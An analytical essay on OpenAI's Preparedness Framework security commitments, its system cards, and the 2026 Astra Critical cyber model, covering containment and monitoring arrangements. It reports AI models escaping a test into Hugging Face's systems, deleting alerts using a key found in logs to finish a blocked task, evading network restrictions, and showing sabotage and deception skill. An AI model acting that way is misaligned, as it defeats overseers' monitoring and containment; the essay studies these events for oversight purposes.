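Aligning with a standard is weaker than holding a certificate, because a company can do it without an outside assessment. But certificates wouldn't be enough to show that a model's weights are secure. An accountant's report on the product for business customers may not cover the research cluster that holds the newest weights. FedRAMP approval covers the service that handles government data, and that service may not involve the weights of an unreleased model.

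None of the four standards establishes whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a particular set of files. Such a service might recruit an engineer, buy a software flaw that nobody else knows about, and wait two years. A company's controls can be well designed and pass an audit, yet all fail against such an attack. The NIST catalogue includes measures against exfiltration among its hundreds of controls, but alignment with it doesn't show which controls a company has adopted or how strictly. Unlike these standards, RAND's security levels are defined by the kind of attacker they are meant to stop.

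OpenAI seems aware that general standards don't quite fit. It says AI-specific standards, which it calls nascent, "may" provide frameworks for the particular problems of securing AI systems. It mentions work by the Cloud Security Alliance and NIST but doesn't commit to adopting these standards.

### "Illustrative" or required

The sixteen practices are in an appendix titled "Illustrative safeguards, controls, and efficacy assessments". In the appendix's introduction, OpenAI warns readers not to take the safeguards as a definitive or comprehensive list of what it will apply to a given launch. Yet the list in C.3 begins with "We will require the following practices for High capability models".

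The practices in C.3 are probably binding. The introduction's warning is about "safeguards", a word OpenAI often uses for protections against misuse and misalignment, as distinct from security controls. For misuse and misalignment, OpenAI gives "possible examples" of measures it "could consider", but in C.3 it writes "will require". The main table also refers to C.3 as the standard that security controls must meet, which would make little sense if C.3 were only a set of examples.

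There is still a weaker case that the practices in C.3 are only examples. The appendix's title includes "controls" alongside "illustrative", and the main table lists the security requirement under the heading "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". OpenAI could have avoided the ambiguity by moving C.3 out of the appendix. The distinction matters mainly for the concrete practices, because OpenAI has so much room to interpret the ones that only state a principle. For example, if OpenAI let one engineer change critical infrastructure alone, it would be breaking a promise if the practices are binding, but only departing from an example if they are illustrative.

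### During development or before deployment

In the section that defines the capability levels, OpenAI requires High models to have "appropriate security controls as they are developed" and safeguards before deployment. Appendix C.3 instead begins by describing security as essential to mitigating the risks "associated with the deployment" of High models. The appendix also includes a reminder that High models need safeguards before deployment and only Critical models need them during development. This reminder doesn't mention security controls, and neither does the blog post in which OpenAI announced version 2.

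Suppose OpenAI trains a model from January to March, finds in May that it has High capability, and releases it in June. If security controls are due during development, they should protect the weights from the moment the model reaches High, perhaps in February. If they are due at deployment, a dangerous model could have weaker protection against theft for four months. The earlier date is the better reading because the passage on capability levels is the only one that directly gives a time for security controls, and because controls against theft only make sense if they are in place once there is a dangerous model to steal.

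Even then, OpenAI may not know in February that the model is High. Version 2 requires the standard tests only "prior to deployment". OpenAI will test a version of the model during development if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. In 2023, it promised tests throughout training. Without them, OpenAI could develop a High model for months before anyone labels it as one.

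The timing matters less after OpenAI's first High model, because the company-wide practices would already be in place and would cover the next model during training, whatever its label. It still matters for measures that apply to one model at a time, such as extra approvals for access.

### If a rival releases a dangerous model

The framework's section on marginal risk lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in a capability area if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

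It is unclear whether "safeguards" includes security controls, because OpenAI uses the word both ways. The framework's next section refers to "safeguards (safety and security controls)", but the contents of a Safeguards Report list "security controls and safeguards" separately. The self-improvement category gives some support to the broader reading. Security is the only protection that the main table requires for that category at High, so the clause would have nothing to adjust in that row unless it covered security.

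The reasoning behind the clause works better when a rival has published its model's weights than when it only sells access. If the published model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, anyone who wants that help can download it, and stealing OpenAI's equivalent adds little. A rival that only sells access through its own servers can still ban accounts or shut the service down, even if its model has poor refusals. Nobody can do that to a stolen copy of OpenAI's model, so lowering security would create a new danger and OpenAI couldn't meet the condition about overall risk.

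The condition about staying more protective would also be hard to meet for security. Anyone can test two chatbots for misbehaviour and compare the results, but companies keep most of their security defences secret, for good reason. OpenAI would have to find out how well a competitor protects its weights, then publish enough about its own security to prove that it does better. If OpenAI had meant the clause to cover weight theft, it would presumably have addressed this difficulty. It could settle the question by adding a sentence that excludes security controls from the clause.

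### What changed from 2023

OpenAI's change log has twelve entries, and none mentions the end of the asset protection baseline. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the revision, warns that the log is incomplete. The security differences are easier to see when the two versions of the framework are compared side by side.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High risk, reached or forecast, in any of four categories | High capability in any of three categories |
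| Aim | To stop people getting around safeguards by exfiltration | To mitigate risks associated with deploying High models |
| Attackers | "Relevant actors", with foreign disinformation groups as an example | "External and internal adversaries" |
| Measures | Three that OpenAI "might" need | Sixteen that it "will require" |
| Access | Possibly an immediate cut to a limited set of named people | "Strictly limited", possibly with more approvals |
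| Assessment | By the Security team | By third-party auditors, and by the Safety Advisory Group through the Safeguards Report |

Version 2 is clearly better in the last row because OpenAI's security staff are no longer the only judges of their own work. OpenAI also commits to far more measures, and an auditor could catch it breaking several of them.

The 2025 revision dropped the measures most closely tied to theft of the model. It replaced the list of named people with a general rule about least privilege, although OpenAI could have kept the list and changed "might require" to "will require". It also dropped the restriction on running a High model outside restricted environments, although workload isolation covers part of that.

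The 2023 baseline was loosely worded, but it explicitly aimed to prevent exfiltration. The 2025 revision also changed that aim: C.3 contains no equivalent, so a company could lose its weights to a persistent attacker and still have met its commitments by following all sixteen practices.

The forecast trigger is probably the most serious loss. Under Version 2's weaker substitute, OpenAI will "start to work on safeguards" before a formal decision if a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. Version 2 sets no deadline for finishing that work, and it is unclear whether security controls count as safeguards.

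The change came at an awkward time. The introduction to version 2 repeated the "on the cusp" warning from OpenAI's deep research card, this time about systems that would "soon" be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm. Such a forecast would have set a deadline for hardening security under the old rules, but under the new ones it only obliged OpenAI to start work.

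## The first models treated as High, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025, two months after publishing version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected its upcoming models to reach High capability in biology. Its blog post, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), also described the protections it was preparing.

Four of the five protections OpenAI lists deal with customers who misuse a model: trained refusals, monitoring software, account suspensions and red-teaming. The fifth is security, which OpenAI describes in three sentences. It protects its weights with access control, infrastructure hardening (removing weak points from servers and networks), egress controls (limits on what data can leave a network) and monitoring. It has also built detection tools and controls specifically against the exfiltration of "high-risk model weights". It supports these with an always-on detection and response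 operation, a threat intelligence team and an insider-risk programme.

This is more specific in two places than Appendix C.3, the High security standard, which doesn't mention weights or limits on outgoing data. But OpenAI doesn't state how tight the limits are or how many people can access the weights, and it doesn't refer to C.3.

OpenAI had already introduced early versions of the whole plan for many current models, including o3, which it rated below High. If these included the security measures, some protection was in place before OpenAI rated any model High. OpenAI also ran capability tests during training, although version 2 generally requires them only before deployment. The board's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the approach, but it is unclear whether the committee saw evidence about the security controls or only the plan.

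### One passage in three system cards

The first release that OpenAI treated as High was ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web, runs code and carries out long tasks for a user. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025), the company chose the High rating in biology and chemistry as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together cross it.

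The rating required OpenAI to meet the High standard for both misuse safeguards and security. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on LessWrong, notes that OpenAI's case for safety had previously relied on its models' lack of dangerous abilities and now depended on its safeguards. That also makes theft of the weights more serious.

The security section of the card has six sentences, or about 130 words, in a chapter on biological safeguards that runs to more than 3,000. OpenAI repeats the June text almost word for word. It adds that it protects customer data and other intellectual property, and that it invests more in security as its models become more capable. The section doesn't refer to C.3, name an attacker or cite an outside auditor.

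The July text weakens the June wording in two small ways. It no longer describes detection and response as "always-on", although round-the-clock monitoring is one of the C.3 requirements that an auditor could check. It also says that OpenAI's programmes "help ensure" that it blocks new threats quickly, rather than "ensuring" it. Both changes may be ordinary editing, and the second is arguably more honest.

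OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, from August 2025, has the same passage with the model's name updated. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, repeats the passage for a new coding model but gives the wrong name, describing how OpenAI protects the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent".

The slip shows that somebody copied the text, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's security stayed the same between July and February. A company that uses the same defences for all its models might reasonably describe them in the same words. However, GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and it would attract different thieves. A ransomware gang with no interest in pathogens might want to steal it. For the same launch, OpenAI wrote a new threat model covering customers who might misuse the model's hacking skills, but left the description of its security unchanged.

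On paper, the cybersecurity rating required no extra protection for the weights, because OpenAI already treated its recent models as High in biology and the two categories share a security standard. OpenAI had judged two earlier coding models below High in cybersecurity, according to its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* and *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card*, but their biology rating already brought them under that standard.

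OpenAI's other descriptions from this period are similarly general. In a document about its partnerships with governments, OpenAI mentions hardware-backed security and strong cryptography, and writes that its measures "scale with the capabilities of our models", but doesn't specify which capabilities call for which measures. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI wrote while developing Astra, names more specific controls, such as isolated testing environments and stronger encryption.

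### What OpenAI tested

In the ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 system cards, OpenAI claims that its biological safeguards keep users from causing severe harm in the ways its threat model describes, and that if harmful help gets through, the company will detect it and respond in time. It also claims that "additional security controls" reduce the risk of somebody stealing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which almost never refuses.

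OpenAI gives a lot of evidence for the claims about misuse, some of it unflattering, but no test result for the claim about theft.

| Launch | Treated as High in | Security test results | Example of a published misuse test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biology and chemistry | None | 16 of 179 red-team submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Biology and chemistry | None | Red-teamers reported 46 potential jailbreaks in about 380 hours; OpenAI thought three contained practically useful information |
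| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity | None | Red-teamers found six complete universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours |

A jailbreak gets a model to give help it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many different requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them. The institute later developed a universal jailbreak against the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex in about ten hours. OpenAI published these results without instructions for repeating the jailbreaks.

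OpenAI could have reported on security in the same way. If it announced that outside testers had spent six weeks trying to reach the weights and failed, a thief would learn very little. Announcing that the testers had succeeded would be riskier, at least until the company fixed the flaw.

The outside testers described in OpenAI's safeguards sections tried to get past the refusals and monitoring, but did not test the defences around the model weights. OpenAI also reports an evaluation of GPT-5.3-Codex by the security company Irregular, but it tested how well the model could attack other systems.

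A thief could end up with a model that has fewer restrictions than the one customers use. Seven experts spent three to five hours each with a similarly unrestricted "helpful-only" version of ChatGPT agent, and rated its success on the biological tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it might compress days of research into minutes, though inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills. In a separate test, OpenAI gave people without a biology background a version of the product as customers would see it. Their average score on questions about anthrax was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. On questions about abrin, a plant poison, it was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. The results of the two tests can't be compared directly because they used different people and tasks.

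At the end of each safeguards section, OpenAI explains why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. It discusses undiscovered jailbreaks, unclear policy boundaries and weaknesses in its programmes for trusted customers, but not theft of the weights. The internal Safeguards Reports may cover theft, since the published sections are summaries that leave out details useful to attackers.

The June post and the security sections of the three cards contain none of the audit results or metrics that OpenAI promises in C.3 to summarise for the public.

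The closest thing to a security finding is in the GPT-5.3-Codex card's section on hacking ability. During tests on simulated networks, the model found that a logging service in OpenAI's test infrastructure exposed secrets. In one exercise, it had set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log, used it to delete the alerts, and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model tried similar methods without success. OpenAI reported the episode as evidence of the model's skill. The flaw was in a test environment, so it shows little about the security of the systems that hold the weights.

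OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) contains figures, including 28 research projects funded from more than a thousand applications. But those projects received grants for cybersecurity research, and the post came out three weeks before version 2 of the framework. OpenAI may have published a proper summary elsewhere, and C.3 sets no deadline for one.

### Risks before release

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 before its release. It tentatively concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, sabotage AI development or replicate itself outside human control. OpenAI also reported METR's concern that, because these risks come from internal use and theft of the model's weights, the best time to act on any serious findings would have passed before METR got access. METR favours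 making such assessments before or during training, with a margin for further progress.

In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI wrote that it had recently realised the framework was ambiguous about when a High cybersecurity model used inside the company needs safeguards against misalignment. It had meant to require them only when the model also has long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without supervision. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had enough of this ability to be dangerous, but it also had no robust test for the ability and relied on substitutes.

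OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so it could detect harmful actions but not block them. The company conceded that this wouldn't be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. It also accepted that a model with strong hacking skills, long-range autonomy and a tendency to copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research could plausibly succeed in doing so.

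Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotage than earlier models when told to attempt it, scoring 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. It acted deceptively in Apollo's tests, but rarely. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model being unable to do harm. OpenAI's monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency towards misalignment, which is a separate argument for its safety and probably the better one here.

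OpenAI may have intended the narrower rule from the start, but it announced the rule at the first launch where the broader reading would have applied. The difference matters considerably for containment, because the narrower rule makes the safeguards depend on an ability that the company couldn't yet measure well.

### Reports of tighter security

The press gave the most concrete accounts of OpenAI's security in 2025; OpenAI's own descriptions cover similar ground in much more general terms. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had overhauled its security to prevent corporate espionage, citing several people close to the company. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, which relays the report, the work began in 2024 and accelerated after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens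 internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) and The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* give further details from the same report.

| Subject | What the press reported | What OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Staff have access only to projects for which they have clearance | Access control |
| Internet connections | Internal systems stay offline unless somebody explicitly approves a connection | Egress controls |
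| Buildings | Biometric checks, including fingerprint scans | Physical security |
| Staff | Stricter vetting | An insider-risk programme |

Dividing information by project is called "tenting". For example, while OpenAI was developing o1 under the codename Strawberry, staff who worked on it could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI replied that the changes were part of a broader investment in security and not a response to one incident. This nearly confirms that OpenAI had tightened security, but it doesn't confirm the particular measures. The three articles don't corroborate one another, since they all rely on the Financial Times and its unnamed sources.

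If the reports are accurate, OpenAI's practice was more precise than its published standard. The tents resemble the list of named people that OpenAI had dropped from the framework in April. An auditor could check the rule on internet connections by trying to open one without approval. But the rule didn't prevent the Hugging Face breakout of July 2026. It may not have covered the test where the breakout began, or it may have failed.

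The measures also don't address distillation, which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. It requires only access to the product, so fingerprint scanners and offline servers wouldn't stop it, though they would help if the same rivals tried to steal the weights.

### The gpt-oss models

None of these controls could protect gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published on 5 August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5. Anyone could download the models, so the case for releasing them under the framework depended on their being below High, even after other people had retrained them.

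In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI reported that the larger model did not reach the indicative thresholds for High in any tracked category. To simulate an attack, its researchers then trained the model to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible on biology tasks and hacking challenges. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach High in either field. The retrained model performed worse than o3, which OpenAI also rated below High.

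This test is much better than asking the published model for dangerous help, because it accounts for what a determined person would do after downloading the weights. OpenAI also has more expertise and computing power than most attackers. But training methods improve, and someone may later find a way to make the same weights more dangerous than OpenAI could.

The retrained gpt-oss was weaker than o3, but this is also limited reassurance because o3 was itself close to the High threshold in biology. In the ChatGPT agent card, published less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had described its previous models as "already on the cusp" of High, and it treated the next model as High after only an incremental improvement. If OpenAI underestimates a model that it keeps on its own servers, it can still strengthen security or withdraw the model, but it could do neither with gpt-oss.

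## Critical capability: the unspecified standard and the Astra model

The sixteen practices in Appendix C.3 apply to High models. OpenAI wrote no such list for Critical models. Instead, beside each of the three Critical thresholds in version 2, it states that it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet "a Critical standard". About sixteen months after publishing version 2, OpenAI had a model, Astra, that it thought might be Critical in cybersecurity.

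### A standard left for later

OpenAI had a fair reason to leave the standard unspecified in April 2025. It had no Critical model, and it is hard to design defences for a model that nobody has seen. The halt clause also gives the company a reason not to wait too long, because once a model crosses the threshold, training must stop until the standard is written.

The clause requires only that OpenAI has "specified" the controls, meaning that someone has written them down. A separate rule requires Critical systems to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so OpenAI must also put controls in place. Neither rule requires OpenAI to publish the standard, so a confidential document could end the halt, and outsiders could not judge its quality.

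"Halt further development" is also vague. OpenAI doesn't state whether it must stop work only on the model that crossed the threshold or also on later versions. In 2023 it allowed itself to continue any work that made a Critical model safer, but the 2025 clause has no such exception and, read literally, would stop that work too.

Section 4.4 of the framework extends the requirement for controls during development to models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI also expects "to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level with any model". OpenAI did not promise this update, but a reader in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that the next version would include the missing standard and arrive before the first Critical model.

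OpenAI's one firm promise about timing was to review the framework at least once a year and "potentially update" it. A review was therefore due by April 2026, but it did not have to lead to any changes.

### A model that can attack its own defences

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI's concern is that an attacker might use such a model to hack "military or industrial systems, or OpenAI infrastructure".

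The last item makes this threshold a special case. A model's ability to design a new pathogen doesn't weaken the security around its weights. But sandboxes, access controls and monitoring systems are software, and a model that can break into many hardened systems can probably break into some of OpenAI's. The security standard for such a model therefore has to hold against attacks by the model itself.

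Security for a Critical cyber model also has to withstand attackers who use the model itself. An employee with bad intentions could ask it for a way around the controls on the weights. A thief who had stolen one version could use it to break in again and steal the next. With a biology model, OpenAI can treat theft, misuse and misbehaviour as fairly separate problems and give each to a different team, but with a Critical cyber model, a failure to prevent one makes the others more likely.

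A fixed list of practices is poorly suited to this threat, because a model trained in June might need only an afternoon to break into a network that penetration testers had failed to breach in March. OpenAI would have to keep testing its defences against its own best models, and strengthen those defences before training a better model. The cyber threshold refers to hardened systems in general, so, unlike the 2023 self-exfiltration threshold, it would not change as OpenAI's defences improved.

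Testing for Critical capability is also difficult, because OpenAI has to let a version of the model with few restrictions attack realistic targets before it knows how secure the test environment should be.

### July to September 2026

The sequence began in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. In its report of 26 August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news article.

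Astra was not involved in this. But on 7 August OpenAI announced that, after several days of tests on Astra, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High in this category. It was introducing stricter security controls for its more capable models and pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. It also set up monitors to read Astra's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, including in training and tests, so that security staff could interrupt risky actions.

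On 18 August OpenAI gave a longer account. It said it had paused reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, engineers strengthened the research systems and tested them with simulated attacks. The company was still holding back its largest planned training run. It had also paused a significant number of Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. It promised to "evolve" the framework.

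OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, though it continued to hold back some smaller experiments. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. AFP reported that the company began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

The evidence for the rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through both.

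The two-week pause does not seem to have been an application of the halt clause, though Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) encourages that reading by stating that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached Critical. OpenAI's post of 18 August, published only eleven days after its first announcement about Astra, describes the pause as though it had finished. If it had, it must have begun by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. In September OpenAI said it had paused after the Hugging Face incident to harden its training systems.

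OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Fortune also reported, so the company avoided naming a single cause. The stop on non-compliant Astra work is more plausibly an application of the halt clause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes that slowdown as required by the framework, and the slowdown immediately followed the finding about Astra.

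### More about containment than theft

OpenAI named eight kinds of security control in its two August posts, and most of them are containment measures.

| Control | Announced | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated testing environments | 7 August | Containment |
| Restricted network and tool access | 7 August | Containment |
| Sandboxed execution | 7 August | Containment |
| Weight protections and encryption | 7 August | Protection against theft |
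| Additional monitoring and detection | 7 August | Both |
| Workload isolation | 18 August | Containment |
| Network isolation | 18 August | Containment, with some protection against theft |
| Continuous security testing | 18 August | Both |

The workload isolation rule covers programs that run code written by a model, and OpenAI extended it to software that a model could compromise through its output. For example, if a program that only reads and scores a model's answers has a flaw, an answer could exploit it.

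As part of continuous security testing, OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, the access rights that people or programs keep even when they don't need them. It was also improving its security logs and using its own models to simulate attacks. Fewer standing privileges would help against a dishonest employee or a stolen account as well as a model.

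The only control aimed directly at theft is the one on weights, which OpenAI describes only as "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", without explaining what it enhanced. The posts of 18 August and 1 September don't mention weights.

The description of monitoring is far more detailed. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

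An auditor could check these rules, and OpenAI had a clear reason to write them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

The new arrangements were tested on 20 September, when an agent in training got past the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. If this was the most serious kind of alert, staff missed the 30-minute deadline. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of barriers.

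It has since built a central system, called Control Room, that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. But a faster switch wouldn't have helped much in September if the delay came from people deciding whether to use it.

OpenAI continued in the same direction in October with *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a post on containment. The company had its strongest models attack the new research environment, and it reports their findings on escaping hardened virtual machines, reaching the internet by new routes and communicating between tasks that should be isolated. A Critical cyber model calls for this kind of test because the attacker improves along with the models.

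In November OpenAI wrote that the July incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. It now describes three layers around research models: sandboxes that restrict a model's privileges, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and a perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

The strictest containment applies only to research. Before releasing a model, OpenAI lets employees use it for everyday work, with access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. The model could then steal data itself or help someone else steal it. OpenAI calls the move to internal use a major change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞, and relies more on the model's alignment, on filters and on monitoring. Monitoring focuses on whether the model sends data out of the company or passes confidential information to an unapproved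 destination.

OpenAI's emphasis on containment makes sense because its known failures in 2026 were failures of containment. The main model in the July incident was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High. If the two were equally good at hacking, a model below Critical was capable enough to break out.

But Astra is also worth more to a thief than any earlier model. In its September post, OpenAI names two "pathways" to severe cyber harm that its safeguards must cover: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions. It doesn't include theft, even though a stolen copy would give malicious people the same abilities with fewer obstacles.

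OpenAI's public case for releasing Astra relies largely on protections that someone who stole the model could avoid or remove. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and at first gives only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

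OpenAI offers better evidence on the other pathway. It took the hardest tasks from the test that led to the July incident and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This suggests that Astra is less inclined to break out, though a model may behave well because it recognises a test. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI later recommended that developers track when models do this. A model's good behaviour also wouldn't prevent a person from stealing it.

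Some of the containment measures also protect the weights. An intruder in a research cluster with no internet connection would struggle to send out several terabytes. Once Astra was on sale, however, copies had to run on servers that answer customers, which OpenAI can't disconnect from the internet in the same way. The unexplained "protections and encryption" presumably matter most on those servers. OpenAI may have excellent defences against theft and good reasons to keep them secret, but it published a lot about containment without revealing details that would help attackers.

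### Whether OpenAI followed its own text

OpenAI says it did. In the September post, it wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections. It concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", the wording of version 2's test.

The dates support OpenAI's position on the halt clause. OpenAI didn't formally designate Astra Critical until 1 September, and by then it had defined new security requirements and restarted its largest run under them. Even if the clause applied from 7 August, OpenAI could argue that the stricter controls it announced that day were the specification, and that it could therefore continue any work that met them.

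OpenAI doesn't appear to have published anything it calls a Critical standard, and none of its three posts on Astra from August and September uses the phrase. The posts give examples of the requirements but not the full set. On 18 August the company wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the preceding weeks, which suggests that it was still completing the standard while some work on Astra continued. On 28 August it restarted a run to develop future versions of Astra, four days before it acknowledged that Astra was Critical.

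| What version 2 says about Critical models | What OpenAI did | Did it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI halts development until it has specified a Critical standard | It paused work that fell short of its new requirements and continued work that met them | Probably, if the new requirements count as the standard |
| Safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk during development | It tightened security from 7 August, and on 1 September judged the safeguards sufficient for release | Outsiders can't tell |
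| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | It announced a rewrite on 18 August and rated Astra under the old text | No |

The halt clause did some good even on the less generous view. OpenAI delayed work it wanted to do, at what it called "great cost", and publicly attributed part of the delay to the framework. A company that wanted to evade the clause could have kept testing Astra for months without reaching a conclusion.

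Its weakness is that OpenAI could satisfy it without showing anyone the standard. Outsiders know only that OpenAI wrote some requirements and judged that it had met them. They have to trust the company on whether the requirements were strict enough, which is a lot to ask for a Critical model.

OpenAI more clearly failed to update the framework, which it had expected to revise before any model reached Critical. It didn't address this directly in its three posts on Astra. The closest it came was on 18 August, when it wrote that progress on its upcoming models had shown the need for a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. That explains why a new version is necessary, but not why OpenAI hadn't written one before it was needed. The company had warned in April 2025 that severe risks were coming soon, so it had time to write one.

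The framework exists so that OpenAI decides what it will require before it has a valuable model waiting for release. Perhaps OpenAI nevertheless preferred to fix its systems first and write the rules afterwards. That order is sensible during an emergency, and engineers who have just seen a model escape will write better rules than they would have a year earlier.

It is also unclear who made the decisions, because the three posts use "we" throughout and don't mention the Safety Advisory Group, the board or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the committee is supposed to have an effective right of approval over the company's actions, including the power to halt model releases. It calls the July incident the most significant test yet of that arrangement. If the committee had insisted on a published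 Critical standard before Astra's release, outsiders could have used it to judge the result.

OpenAI seems to have graded its security internally. On 18 August it wrote that it required "the strictest level of security safeguards" for work involving Astra or cyber models, which implies that there are less strict levels. Its monitoring rules also vary by model. They cover all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and every use of tools for Astra. These requirements don't identify an attacker that each level should stop, and OpenAI hasn't explained how they relate to High and Critical.

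### The promised rewrite

OpenAI appears not to have published a new version of the framework by early December 2026. It announced the rewrite on 18 August without setting a date, and said the new version would bring together its safeguards across training and deployment and better reflect the abilities of future models.

The May 2026 document for regulators isn't the missing update, since OpenAI presented it as an application of the existing framework.

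OpenAI came closer in September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power rely on them. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admitted that it couldn't yet make such documents as rigorous as those in older industries, and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

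A rule like this would fill a large gap in version 2, which generally requires standard tests only before deployment. Before each run, someone would have to explain in writing why the containment was good enough.

The guidelines are fairly concrete about containment. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to attack their own sandboxes with models from the run in progress, and to test every service a model could access. OpenAI also recommends storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and setting alerts that automatically pause a run. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", but did not make clear whether it meant a new version of the Preparedness Framework or a separate document.

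The November post covers the stages that the September guidelines left out. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers. It says it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The posts since August contain much of what a Critical standard for containment would need: training without internet access, several independent barriers, constant attacks by the company's best models, and a quick way to stop.

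These practices lack the force of a policy. Employees can report violations of the framework, and OpenAI promises to investigate the reports and correct any violations it confirms. But this process doesn't clearly apply to a practice that OpenAI has only described in a blog post. For example, if OpenAI reconnected a training cluster to the internet next year, it would breach the framework only if the framework required the cluster to stay disconnected.

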